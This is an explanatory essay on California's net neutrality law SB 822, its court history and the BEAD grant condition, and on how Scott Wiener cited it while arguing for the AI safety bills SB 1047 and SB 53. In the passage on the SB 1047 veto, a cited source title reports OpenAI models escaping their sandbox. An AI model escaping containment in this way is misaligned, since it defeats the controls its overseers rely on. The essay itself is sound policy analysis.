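# California's net neutrality law SB 822 as a precedent for Scott Wiener's AI bills

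## The federal repeal of net neutrality and California's 2018 law

The California Internet Consumer Protection and Net Neutrality Act of 2018, or SB 822, bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful internet traffic or selling priority for it. California enacted it after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications under powers from Congress, repealed very similar nationwide rules. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, later cited it in arguing for two AI safety bills, as an example of California acting when the federal government had not. The comparison matters for AI law because both subjects raise the question of whether the federal government can decline to regulate an industry and also stop the states from regulating it. The law-journal article *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws* discusses the FCC's 2018 repeal under the heading of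 "preemption by nonregulation".

### Net neutrality and the FCC's powers

Net neutrality is the rule that internet providers may not block or slow lawful internet traffic, or charge to give some of it priority. The Ninth Circuit's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the federal appeals ruling on SB 822, compares the internet to a highway on which data are the cars and providers control the exit ramps to homes and businesses. The case for net neutrality starts from that control, because providers can use it to block traffic, slow it or charge for priority, and they have a motive to do so when the traffic competes with something they sell.

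Madison River Communications, a North Carolina company that ran rural telephone companies, had a financial motive to block internet calls. By 2005 firms such as Vonage were selling phone calls over the internet (VoIP), and Krim (2005), in *Phone Company Settles in Blocking of Internet Calls*, reported that unlimited calling cost as little as $20 a month. A Madison River customer with a broadband line could therefore stop paying Madison River for calls. In February 2005 the FCC began looking into allegations that the company was blocking the ports (numbered channels that networks use to sort traffic by application) that VoIP used. Three weeks later the company settled, and under the FCC's *Consent Decree* (2005) it paid $15,000 and promised not to block VoIP. Both sides agreed that the decree was not a finding of a violation, though the Ninth Circuit later cited it as one.

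The FCC ran that investigation under section 201(b) of the Communications Act, which is in Title II. The FCC's power over a service depends on which title of the Act governs it. Title II governs "telecommunications services", which carry a customer's information, unaltered, between points the customer chooses. Title I covers "information services", which offer a capability for storing, retrieving or processing information by means of telecommunications. Title II companies are common carriers. Their charges and practices must be just and reasonable, they may not discriminate unreasonably, and the FCC has broad, express power to make rules for them. The FCC has only "ancillary" authority over Title I services, which means it may make a rule only where it needs the rule to carry out another duty Congress gave it.

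Broadband can fit either description, because it carries data but also includes functions such as looking up website addresses. In the 2005 *Brand X* case, the Supreme Court left the choice to the FCC.

For years the FCC tried to protect net neutrality while keeping broadband in Title I. In 2008 it ordered Comcast to stop secretly slowing BitTorrent, a file-sharing application, but in 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the order because the agency had no authority to issue it. The FCC then wrote general rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination, which the same court struck down in 2014.

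The FCC responded by reclassifying broadband under Title II. Its 2015 order, *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet*, banned outright blocking, throttling (deliberate slowing) and paid prioritization (favoring some traffic for money or to benefit an affiliate). The order also prohibited unreasonable interference with users or "edge providers", the companies that offer websites, applications and devices, and strengthened an existing duty to disclose network practices. In response to the complaint that Title II was built for telephone monopolies, the FCC declined to apply 27 of its provisions and renounced industry-wide rate regulation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2016.

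### The repeal and the attempt to bind the states

A new administration took office six months after that ruling. On December 14, 2017, the FCC voted to return broadband to Title I and drop the conduct rules but keep a disclosure requirement. The FCC's order, *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018), argued that transparency was enough to protect openness and that the conduct rules cost more than they were worth. The repeal took effect in June 2018.

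The FCC also tried to stop states and local governments from restoring the rules it had repealed. Seven weeks before the vote, Verizon had sent the agency a white paper, *FCC Authority to Preempt State Broadband Laws* (2017), in which it urged a uniform national framework and argued that the FCC had ample authority to impose one. The final order contained a passage, now called the Preemption Directive, that purported to override "any state or local requirements that are inconsistent with the federal deregulatory approach", including any that would bring back the repealed rules. Yet in the same order, as the Ninth Circuit later pointed out, the FCC concluded that it had no statutory authority to adopt net neutrality conduct rules once broadband was back in Title I.

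Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it comes in three kinds:

- **Express preemption** rests on the words of a federal statute. Section 253 of the Communications Act, which *The Preemption Predicament* discusses, lets the FCC override state laws that prevent any company from offering telecommunications service.
- **Conflict preemption** applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In a 1978 case the federal government had the power to ban large oil tankers from Puget Sound and chose not to, and the Supreme Court held that the state could not impose the ban itself.
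- **Field preemption** applies when federal law covers a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room. States may not run their own registration schemes for foreign nationals, for example, even ones that match the federal scheme.

The Preemption Directive was the FCC's attempt to expressly preempt state law. An agency has less power to do this than Congress does. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Stepping In*, the FCC can displace state law only within its regulatory jurisdiction.

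### What SB 822 prohibits

Other states also responded to the repeal, but California's law went furthest. According to *SB 822* (2018), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's staff analysis of the bill, legislators in 29 states had introduced more than 65 net neutrality bills by August 2018, and Oregon, Vermont and Washington had enacted laws.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 822* (2018) applies to fixed and mobile broadband "provided to customers in California". What counts is where the customer is, whatever the location of the provider's headquarters or the website's servers. The law covers the standard plans that households, small businesses, schools and libraries buy, and leaves out contracts that large organizations negotiate individually. It prohibits:

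- blocking lawful content, applications, services or harmless devices;
- slowing or otherwise degrading traffic according to what it is or who sent it;
- charging edge providers for access to the provider's customers;
- paid prioritization;
- certain kinds of zero-rating, which means exempting some traffic from a customer's data allowance;
- evading these bans at the points where other networks hand traffic over to the provider.

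SB 822 also includes the catch-all standard and the disclosure duty from the FCC's 2015 rules. It still lets providers manage their networks for technical reasons. Customers cannot waive the law's protections.

The statute does not say who enforces it. It declares the practices unlawful, and California's unfair competition law already allows the Attorney General and district attorneys to sue over unlawful business practices. In *State Senate Passes Senator Wiener's Net Neutrality Bill*, Scott Wiener's office described enforcement as the Attorney General's job. A June 2018 draft would also have let injured consumers sue for damages under a separate consumer statute, but the enacted text omits that clause.

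SB 822 tracks the FCC's 2015 rules almost word for word on blocking, throttling, paid prioritization, the catch-all standard and disclosure. The argument in Sacramento was about the bill's other provisions. The 2015 rules were short and came at the end of an order of more than 300 pages that explained how the FCC meant to apply them. Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor who supported the bill, argued that other states had copied only the rules and so lost the protections in the explanation. Van Schewick (2018) wrote in *Gov. Jerry Brown Signs SB 822, Restoring Net Neutrality to California* that the California law restored the whole order. A coalition of industry groups told the Assembly committee that the bill went well beyond the order.

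The industry had the stronger argument on zero-rating. A phone company that owns a video service might exempt it from the monthly data cap while a rival's videos count toward the cap. The FCC did not ban that in 2015. As Access Now noted in *Net neutrality rules ban fast and slow lanes*, the agency promised only to examine such plans case by case under the catch-all standard. SB 822 bans outright both zero-rating that a third party pays for and zero-rating of only some services in a category. A provider may still exempt traffic regardless of its type, for instance by making all data free at night, as long as no outside company pays for it. Exempting every video service without outside payment would avoid both bans but would still have to meet the catch-all standard.

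Wiener replied that the FCC had been preparing to act against anti-competitive zero-rating plans before the 2016 election changed its course. In December 2016 the agency did tell AT&T of its preliminary view that the company's plan harmed competition, but a preliminary view in one case is much weaker than a statutory ban. The FCC had also chosen case-by-case review, again weaker than a ban, for the points where networks hand traffic to each other. Van Schewick wanted a firmer rule there because large providers had used those points between 2013 and 2015 to slow sites for tens of millions of customers.

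### From introduction to signature

Wiener introduced SB 822 in January 2018. According to Tellus Venture's *California senate considers expanded net neutrality rights and enforcement tools*, the bill was little more than a statement of intent at that point. He then amended it to ban a long list of practices, and the state Senate passed it 23 to 12 in May.

Late on June 19, the night before SB 822's hearing in the Assembly Communications and Conveyance Committee, the committee's chair, Los Angeles Democrat Miguel Santiago, proposed amendments. The next morning the committee adopted them 8–0 before Wiener had testified. "It is no longer a net neutrality bill," Wiener said afterwards, according to Benton's *California net neutrality bill 'eviscerated' in Assembly committee meeting*. He asked to withdraw the bill, but the committee advanced it over his objection.

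The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 822* (2018), a staff analysis for the next hearing, confirms his description of the amendments. It lists the deletions, which include the zero-rating bans, the ban on charging edge providers for access and the rule on handover points. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the maneuver a bait and switch on behalf of AT&T and Comcast. Miguel Santiago stood by it in a statement from his office, *Assemblymember Miguel Santiago Issues Statement* (2018), and pointed out that there was still a bill to work on.

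Staff of the privacy committee suggested requiring providers to comply with the 2015 order itself instead of arguing over what was in it, but nobody took up the suggestion. Wiener asked the committee to pass the weakened bill unchanged, because a defeat there would have ended the matter for the year, and it did so on June 26. Blum (2018), in *"Fake net neutrality bill" moves ahead in California assembly*, reported that Wiener would withdraw the bill later if it stayed in that form.

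By then Santiago was facing a flood of calls, online memes about his contributions from AT&T, and a rebuke from Nancy Pelosi, the leader of the House Democrats. On July 5 he and Wiener announced a deal. Cooper (2018), in *California senators reach agreement on net neutrality bill*, described it as the end of a bitter fight among Democrats, with the key provisions back in. The restored zero-rating bans, ban on access charges and rule on handover points are all in section 3101 of the enacted law.

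The Assembly approved the restored bill 61–18 on August 30, and the Senate agreed 27–12 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB822* (2018). Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 30.

### The two sides, and Wiener's case for state action

The companies that the law would bind opposed it, along with their allies. AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile, Sprint, CenturyLink and Frontier registered their opposition, as did the wireless lobby CTIA, the state cable association, the California Chamber of Commerce and dozens of local business and community groups, including the state conference of the NAACP. The companies insisted that they favored an open internet, but argued that state-by-state rules would burden a service that crosses state lines, raise costs and discourage investment. The cable association added that even the FCC's 2015 order had treated state regulation of the internet as unworkable.

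The ACLU of California, EFF, consumer groups, the Writers Guild of America West and many smaller internet companies, including Reddit, GitHub, Etsy, Twilio and Vimeo, supported the bill. Pelosi, state Attorney General Xavier Becerra and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under Obama, also backed it. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance used Google, Facebook and Amazon as its examples of edge providers, but listed them as neither supporters nor opponents. The technology industry was therefore not fighting the law as the telephone and cable companies were.

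Wiener's argument hardly changed all year. In May he recalled that after the repeal "we said we would step in". After the August votes he said that "California had to step in" (Gizmodo, *California Gives ISPs the Finger*), and at the signing he spoke of the state's "responsibility to step in" (Gizmodo, *California Net Neutrality Bill Signed Into Law*). He made the argument most fully in his statement to the Assembly committee, where he said that when the federal government abandons its duty and its authority over an industry, "it is up to the states to protect their residents".

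That claim about political duty would apply to almost any subject on which Washington does nothing. Wiener also objected more narrowly to a government that withdraws and then bars others from acting. Two days after the signing, when the Justice Department had already sued to block the law, he attacked the Trump administration in a release from Miguel Santiago's office, *Legislators Gather in Support of California's Net Neutrality Bill* (2018): "In their world, *no one* is allowed to protect an open internet."

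Staff of the privacy committee had thought the Preemption Directive was vulnerable mainly because 22 states were suing to overturn the whole repeal. Van Schewick offered an argument that would work even if the repeal survived. She reasoned that an agency with no power to regulate has no power to preempt state law, and the FCC had just declared that it had no power to regulate broadband providers.

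## How the 2018 law survived in court

Between 2019 and 2024, three federal appeals courts accepted the argument van Schewick had made for SB 822, that an agency without the power to regulate broadband cannot stop the states from regulating it. The Justice Department dropped its suit against the California law first. The trade associations that had also sued to block the law never got an injunction and dropped their suit before trial, so California never got a final judgment that the law was valid.

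### From the first lawsuits to the appeal

The Justice Department sued as soon as Governor Brown signed the bill. According to JURIST's *DOJ drops challenge to California net neutrality law* (2021), the department accused California of second-guessing the federal approach to the internet and argued that federal law preempted SB 822. Four trade associations filed a separate suit with similar claims: ACA Connects (smaller cable operators), NCTA (the cable industry), CTIA (wireless companies) and USTelecom (telephone companies). The two suits became one case in federal district court in Sacramento.

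Both sides then agreed to put the case on hold. California and other states were already challenging the FCC's repeal in the D.C. Circuit, in *Mozilla v. FCC*, and that court's ruling would decide whether the Preemption Directive stood. SB 822 formally took effect on January 1, 2019, but the state promised not to enforce it while that case was pending, as Stanford Law School's *ISPs Drop Legal Fight Against California Net Neutrality Law* (2022) recounts.

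In October 2019, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's decision to move broadband back to Title I, because the Supreme Court had left that choice to the agency in *Brand X*. Two of the three judges considered themselves bound by *Brand X* but doubted that it still fit the facts, since people now buy broadband mainly for the connection and care much less about the extras that had made it look like an information service.

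The court struck down the Preemption Directive, with one judge dissenting. Congress had put the FCC's regulatory powers in Title II and in the titles that cover radio and cable. The majority reasoned that once the FCC had taken broadband out of all of them, it had no power left on which to base preemption. Congress could have let the agency cancel state authority "just by washing its hands of its own regulatory authority", but had not.

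Judge Stephen Williams's dissent is the best statement of the other side, and Spiwak sets it out at length in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* Williams thought the majority had put the FCC in an absurd position. The agency could protect strict rules from state interference, but if it decided that an industry would do better with light rules, the states could undo that decision. Williams also argued that the FCC had chosen not to use its power but had not renounced it, since it could move broadband back to Title II whenever it liked.

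The majority left the FCC free to argue, law by law, that a state's rules undermined the repeal order. The court said it could not judge such a claim, known as conflict preemption, without a specific state law to review. Williams replied that on the majority's reasoning no state law could ever conflict with the order, because the majority saw nothing in Title I for a state law to conflict with.

The California case resumed in the summer of 2020, and in August the associations renewed their request for a preliminary injunction. The Justice Department voluntarily dismissed its suit on February 8, 2021, according to *United States v. California*, a case page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported the challenge. The suit ended because the presidency had changed hands, before any judge had ruled on the government's claims. The courts still considered preemption because the associations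 continued their own case with much the same arguments.

On February 23, 2021, Judge John Mendez heard the associations' motion for an injunction and denied it from the bench, without a written opinion. His reasoning was close to the D.C. Circuit's. The ruling let California enforce the law, and the associations appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

### Ray, Louisiana and the power to preempt

The three-judge panel ruled unanimously for California on January 28, 2022. To get an injunction, the associations had to show that they would probably win the case, that they would suffer irreparable harm otherwise, and that fairness and the public interest favored an injunction. The Ninth Circuit found that they had not met the first requirement, so it did not consider the others.

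The associations argued that SB 822 conflicted with the policy behind the repeal, which was to have no net neutrality rules anywhere. They did not challenge *Mozilla*, and by then they had conceded that the FCC could not adopt such rules under Title I.

The best precedent for the associations challenging SB 822 was *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Transportation's decision not to ban large tankers from Puget Sound preempted Washington State's ban. The associations argued that the FCC had likewise considered net neutrality rules and decided against them.

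Judge Mary Schroeder, who wrote the opinion, answered that the Secretary had kept the power to ban tankers, whereas the FCC had given up its power over net neutrality. She thought the case was more like *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). That case concerned depreciation, the rate at which telephone companies write off the cost of their equipment, which affects the prices they charge. To increase competition in telephone service, the FCC ordered new depreciation methods and told state regulators that they could not use their own, even when setting prices for calls within the state. The Supreme Court held that the FCC could not override the states, even to advance its national policy, because the Communications Act denies it power over those prices. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, an agency could give itself powers that Congress had withheld.

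The situation was not an exact match for *Louisiana*. Congress had never given the FCC power over in-state telephone prices, but the FCC had held power over broadband from 2015 to 2018 and chose to give it up. The associations therefore argued that reclassification was an exercise of the agency's discretion, not an abdication. Schroeder agreed that it was discretionary but held that it removed the FCC's authority. The FCC had admitted this in the repeal order, and its failed attempts to protect net neutrality under Title I before 2015 also supported her conclusion. This reasoning refutes the claim that the FCC had the power in 2022, but it does not fully answer Williams's point that the agency could take the power back.

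One of the associations' two further arguments about the repeal order relied on *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The associations argued that because *Chevron* let agencies rely on policy when choosing between readings, the policy behind the FCC's choice should bind the states. The court, following *Mozilla*, replied that an agency's permission to choose a definition does not allow it to impose its reasons for that choice on everyone else.

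The other argument relied on a 1994 ruling from the Ninth Circuit itself. In the 1980s the FCC had stopped requiring the regional telephone companies to run their information services as separate operations. It adopted milder safeguards and barred states from requiring separation. The Ninth Circuit upheld that bar because a company that obeyed the states could not have used the freedom the federal rules gave it. In 2018, by contrast, the FCC repealed its conduct rules without adopting milder ones. It kept a disclosure duty, but the court saw no sign that this duty displaced every stricter state rule.

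### The Communications Act and customers in California

The associations also claimed that SB 822 conflicted with the Communications Act. Under one provision, a company counts as a common carrier "under this chapter" only insofar as it provides telecommunications services. Another provision treats some mobile services similarly. The associations argued that if federal law forbids common-carrier treatment of broadband, states cannot impose it. The court noted that the words "under this chapter" restrict how the FCC may use its powers under the Act and do not mention the states. Elsewhere in the Act, Congress expressly preempted state law, for example by forbidding states to regulate the prices of mobile service. When Congress amended the Act in 1996, it added that the amendments do not override state law unless they expressly say so.

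The remaining argument was field preemption, the claim that only the federal government can regulate communication between states. Almost any use of the internet crosses a state line, so accepting this argument would have invalidated nearly all state regulation of broadband. The court rejected it for several reasons. The first was that SB 822 covers only service "provided to customers in California". In a 2014 case against CNN, the Ninth Circuit had held that a California law on captions for online video did not in practice regulate wholly interstate conduct, because it applied only when people in California were watching. The court took the same view of SB 822.

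Under the Act, federal and state power also overlap. The same wires carry local and interstate traffic, and the Supreme Court had said in *Louisiana* that authority over the two could not be divided cleanly. Maine, Nevada and Minnesota already required broadband providers to get customers' permission before sharing their data. Even in its repeal order, the FCC accepted that states could police fraud and enforce fair business practices. If only the federal government could regulate the field, Congress would have had no reason to write express preemption clauses into the Act.

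### What the ruling left undecided

The Ninth Circuit upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction against SB 822 but did not declare the law valid. Judge J. Clifford Wallace agreed with the opinion but wrote separately to warn that parties should not "read too much into" such rulings, since the facts at trial may look very different. He also criticized the parties for letting the case sit for nearly a year during the appeal.

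How much this warning matters depends on the claim. Whether an agency without regulatory power can preempt is a question of law, so evidence at trial seems unlikely to have changed the answer. Evidence could matter more for a claim under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional limit on state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce. Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), a law firm, noted that the associations could still try to prove at trial that SB 822 in practice imposed significant costs or obligations on service outside California.

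Within weeks of Mendez's ruling, AT&T stopped favoring its own video services nationwide, while Verizon dropped a similar practice only for Californians, according to Stanford Law School. The law therefore seems to have had effects outside California, even though Verizon's response suggests that a company could comply in that state alone.

On February 11, 2022, the associations asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to the Free State Foundation's *Rehearing Requested in Ninth Circuit on California's Net Neutrality Law* (2022), they argued that the original panel had misread *Mozilla*, and that *Mozilla* never held that the FCC had given up its authority in a way that ruled out conflict preemption. Much of the panel's opinion is about conflict preemption, so the Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting the associations, was unfair to complain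 that the panel had dealt almost exclusively with express preemption. But the panel settled the conflict question with the premise that *Mozilla* had used against express preemption. That left very little of the opening for conflict preemption that the D.C. Circuit had described, as Williams had predicted.

The court denied rehearing on April 20. Eggerton (2022) reported that no judge had asked for a vote. The associations did not go to the Supreme Court, and on May 4 they and California agreed to dismiss the suit. "The case is finally over," state Attorney General Rob Bonta said in an Associated Press report carried as CBS News' *'We've Secured A Free And Open Internet'*. But the dismissal was without prejudice, so the associations can sue again.

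### Later rulings on New York's law and the FCC's 2024 rules

*ACA Connects* binds federal courts in the western states of the Ninth Circuit, including Oregon and Washington, which also have net neutrality laws. Elsewhere, it is only persuasive authority, as the Congressional Research Service explained. The Eighth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in 2018, in a case about Minnesota's regulation of internet calls. It held that states may not regulate information services at all, because any such rule conflicts with a federal policy of "nonregulation". The Supreme Court declined to review that decision, but Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of not regulating is "Law" that can override state law.

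The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth Circuit in April 2024, in *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James*. New York's Affordable Broadband Act of 2021 requires providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for $15 a month or a faster one for $20. A district court had blocked it in June 2021, partly because it thought state price controls conflicted with the FCC's decision to leave broadband unregulated. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that federal law could not have occupied the field, because Title I has no framework for regulating broadband prices, and that the FCC could not preempt price rules it had no power to make. Price control is a heavier intervention than net neutrality, so *James* extended the principle further than *ACA Connects* had.

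These victories depended on broadband's classification under Title I, which the FCC could apparently change. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had filed a brief for California, thought the 2022 ruling would let states go beyond any new federal rules. The Congressional Research Service was rightly more cautious, pointing out that moving broadband back to Title II would remove the obstacle to preemption on which the Ninth Circuit had relied.

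In May 2024 the FCC made that move and restored national net neutrality rules. The Sixth Circuit struck them down in January 2025 in *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so the judges did not have to defer to the FCC's reading of the statute. They rejected that reading and held that broadband is an information service.

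The industry won the Sixth Circuit case, but the result probably makes SB 822 safer from the FCC. Williams had objected in *Mozilla* that the agency could return to Title II at will. If the Sixth Circuit is right, the FCC cannot do that, and broadband looks much more like the telephone prices in *Louisiana*, where Congress had never given the agency the power it claimed. Congress could still preempt the state laws.

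### Federal broadband grants and the law's present status

SB 822's best-documented effects came without a lawsuit by the state. *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026) uses the changes at AT&T and Verizon in 2021 as its main evidence that such protections work mostly through a credible threat of enforcement. Since late 2025, the federal government has been trying to remove that threat through the terms of a grant.

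In 2021 Congress created BEAD, a program of about $42 billion to extend broadband to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, distributes the money. In October 2025 Arielle Roth, the official in charge, announced that states taking the money must exempt the funded providers from net neutrality and price rules throughout the state (Brodkin 2025, *Trump admin demands states exempt ISPs from net neutrality and price laws*). The statute that created the program forbids regulating broadband rates, and in remarks published by NTIA (2025), Roth called state net neutrality rules a form of rate regulation.

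The argument that SB 822 regulates prices is weak for most of the law, because a ban on blocking or slowing traffic sets no price. The argument is stronger for the ban on charging edge providers for access to customers, which in effect fixes a price of zero.

The requirement became Condition 50 of the grant terms. According to NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026), a state that signs has committed not to enforce against a funded provider any rule that "imposes net neutrality, open access, or other utility-style rules". The agency defines net neutrality rules to include bans on blocking, throttling and paid prioritization, as well as general conduct standards, a definition that covers the core of SB 822.

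NTIA awarded California $1.42 billion on August 31, 2026, to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Van Schewick calculated that the condition would last fourteen years and that about 69% of the money would go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon's satellite service and SpaceX's Starlink. The condition would cover all of these companies' broadband service in California, including mobile, and the state would have to write the same promise into its contract with each provider. SB 822 would still apply to companies that took no grant, but two of the three big wireless carriers would be exempt.

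The rule from *ACA Connects*, that an agency without regulatory power cannot preempt state law, is little help here because Condition 50 is a promise the state makes in exchange for money. California would need other arguments, for example that NTIA had no authority to demand the promise or that the promise means less than NTIA thinks. Van Schewick urged Governor Gavin Newsom to challenge the condition in court before accepting the award.

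Governor Newsom accepted California's federal broadband grant on November 3, 2026, making it the last state to do so, and the state said that it stood behind its net neutrality law (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). Consumer advocates and telecommunications lawyers had objected, fearing that the grant's conditions would effectively nullify the law (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). New York had also accepted its grant, despite its broadband price law.

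When California accepted the award, it sent the Commerce Department a letter that called the terms vague and denied that they overrode state law. Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the administration was giving the state's concerns little weight. NTIA maintains that the award terms still control, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). SB 822 remains in force, but if California tries to enforce it against a funded provider such as AT&T or Comcast, the company will probably cite the state's signed acceptance of the terms in its defense.

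## How Wiener invoked the 2018 law for SB 1047 and SB 53

Between August 2024 and February 2026, Scott Wiener cited net neutrality at least four times as an example of California acting on technology when Congress had not. He used it first to defend SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and later to defend SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025. It was never his main example, and he cited California's data privacy law, also passed in 2018, more often. The organizations that sponsored SB 1047 did not mention net neutrality in the statements they issued with Wiener when the Assembly passed the bill and when Newsom vetoed it.

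### What the two AI bills required

SB 1047 was meant to stop advanced AI from causing "critical harms", such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed a threshold of computing power. According to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), the final version required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing or enabling a critical harm, publish a safety protocol, assess a model before using or releasing it, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill let the state Attorney General sue developers that broke these rules.

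Earlier drafts were stricter. Under the March version, a developer could not start training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Developers also had to certify their safety findings to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped the agency and the perjury penalty in August, and the bill then passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, as Bustamante (2024) recounts in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*.

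Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He also appointed a working group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on its report.

SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it has no audit requirement, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. Wiener called SB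 1047 "a liability law" and SB 53 "a transparency law" in an October 2025 interview with Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025).

That description slightly understates what SB 53 requires. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance. But the company decides what to promise in the framework. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the outcome as transparency and incident reporting "without substantive safety mandates".

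### When Wiener cited net neutrality

Wiener made the argument from California's record on at least six occasions:

| Date | Occasion | Examples he gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | Letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren | Data privacy, social media, net neutrality |
| August 21, 2024 | Reply to OpenAI | Data privacy |
| Late August 2024 | Press statement on SB 1047 | Data privacy, social media |
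| September 29, 2024 | Statement on the veto | Data privacy, net neutrality |
| October 21, 2025 | Podcast interview | Net neutrality, data privacy |
| February 9, 2026 | State of the Net speech | Data privacy, net neutrality, protecting minors on social media |

Wiener made this argument most fully in his letter to Lofgren, a Californian and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had written to him opposing SB 1047. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he answered that Congress had passed no law on data privacy or net neutrality, and nothing on the harms of social media except the TikTok ban. California, he wrote, "has repeatedly stepped in" on all three subjects. He had also talked about "stepping in" throughout the 2018 campaign. Because AI was advancing fast and could do serious damage, he concluded, "we have a duty to use our authority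 to safeguard the public".

Wiener was careful to write specifically about Congress. The FCC had restored national net neutrality rules three months earlier, so he could not accurately have said that the whole federal government had done nothing.

OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill on August 21, saying it preferred federal regulation. Wiener replied that by OpenAI's reasoning, California "never would have passed its data privacy law", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. A few days later, Fortune (2024) quoted him on California's habit of filling "the void left by Congressional inaction" and gave privacy and social media as his examples. The privacy law may have been a better example than SB 822 for this audience, since it binds technology companies rather than internet providers.

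In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity for California to lead on technology, "just as we did around data privacy and net neutrality".

The comparison was almost absent from the campaign for SB 53. A July 2025 release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, does mention the net neutrality law, but in connection with CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would create, and presents both as ways to widen access to technology. The legislative findings in SB 53 cite the working group and the AI companies' voluntary commitments but mention no earlier state technology law.

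Wiener made the argument again on *Scaling Laws* three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, adding that Ajit Pai, who chaired the FCC during the repeal, had tried to remove the federal rules and stop the states from replacing them. Wiener likened this to Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 proposal to bar state AI laws without federal rules in their place, which the Senate rejected 99–1. In his February 2026 speech at State of the Net, a technology policy conference in Washington, he called it "absurd" for Congress to do nothing and also forbid the states to do anything. Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* quotes that remark and paraphrases his list of subjects on which Congress had failed to act.

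This later argument is closer to Wiener's 2018 argument than the one he made for SB 1047. In August 2024 Congress was slow to act on AI, but by 2025 some federal politicians wanted to leave AI unregulated and stop states from regulating it too. Wiener had made the same complaint about the FCC in 2018.

Wiener later ran for Congress on a platform of making both California's net neutrality rules and its AI safety rules national, as Mission Local (2026) reported in May. He won the seat in November, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

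### The argument and its premises

Put together from these statements, the argument runs:

1. Congress is not acting on the risks of AI and is unlikely to do so soon.
2. California has acted before when Congress did not, on privacy and net neutrality.
3. The damage that opponents predicted on those occasions did not happen.
4. California should therefore act on AI.

The first premise has held up well, since the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI two years after the veto. Wiener's opponents mostly did not deny that Congress was slow, but argued that AI safety was a federal matter anyway. OpenAI argued that SB 1047 dealt with national security risks, such as biological and nuclear weapons, which are the federal government's responsibility. Rozenshtein made a better argument. He accepted that California could legally regulate the labs, but pointed out that the way Anthropic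 or OpenAI builds its next model affects people in Minnesota just as much as Californians. "Isn't that kind of why we have Congress?" he asked. His argument is harder to make against SB 822, which covers internet service that companies sell to customers in California.

Wiener agreed with much of this. He told Rozenshtein that a patchwork of 50 state laws would not be ideal, and in 2024 he had said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode SB 1047. He worried that Congress would instead pass a weak law that overrode the states. Waiting for Congress would have meant two more years without a federal law, though none of this really answers Rozenshtein's question about who ought to decide.

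The second premise is true as history, though SB 822 and the AI bills filled very different kinds of gap.

Net neutrality offers little support for the third premise. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren warned that AI companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. She noted that Meta had recently declined to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. Wiener replied by letter that people made such predictions whenever California regulated and that they had "consistently proven false", citing the privacy law as his example. SB 822 would have been a poor example because a cable company cannot move its network out of the state, and in 2018 the providers had warned mainly about higher costs and lower investment. Wiener's letter also made the stronger argument that SB 1047 applied to any company doing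 business in California, so moving the head office would not have helped.

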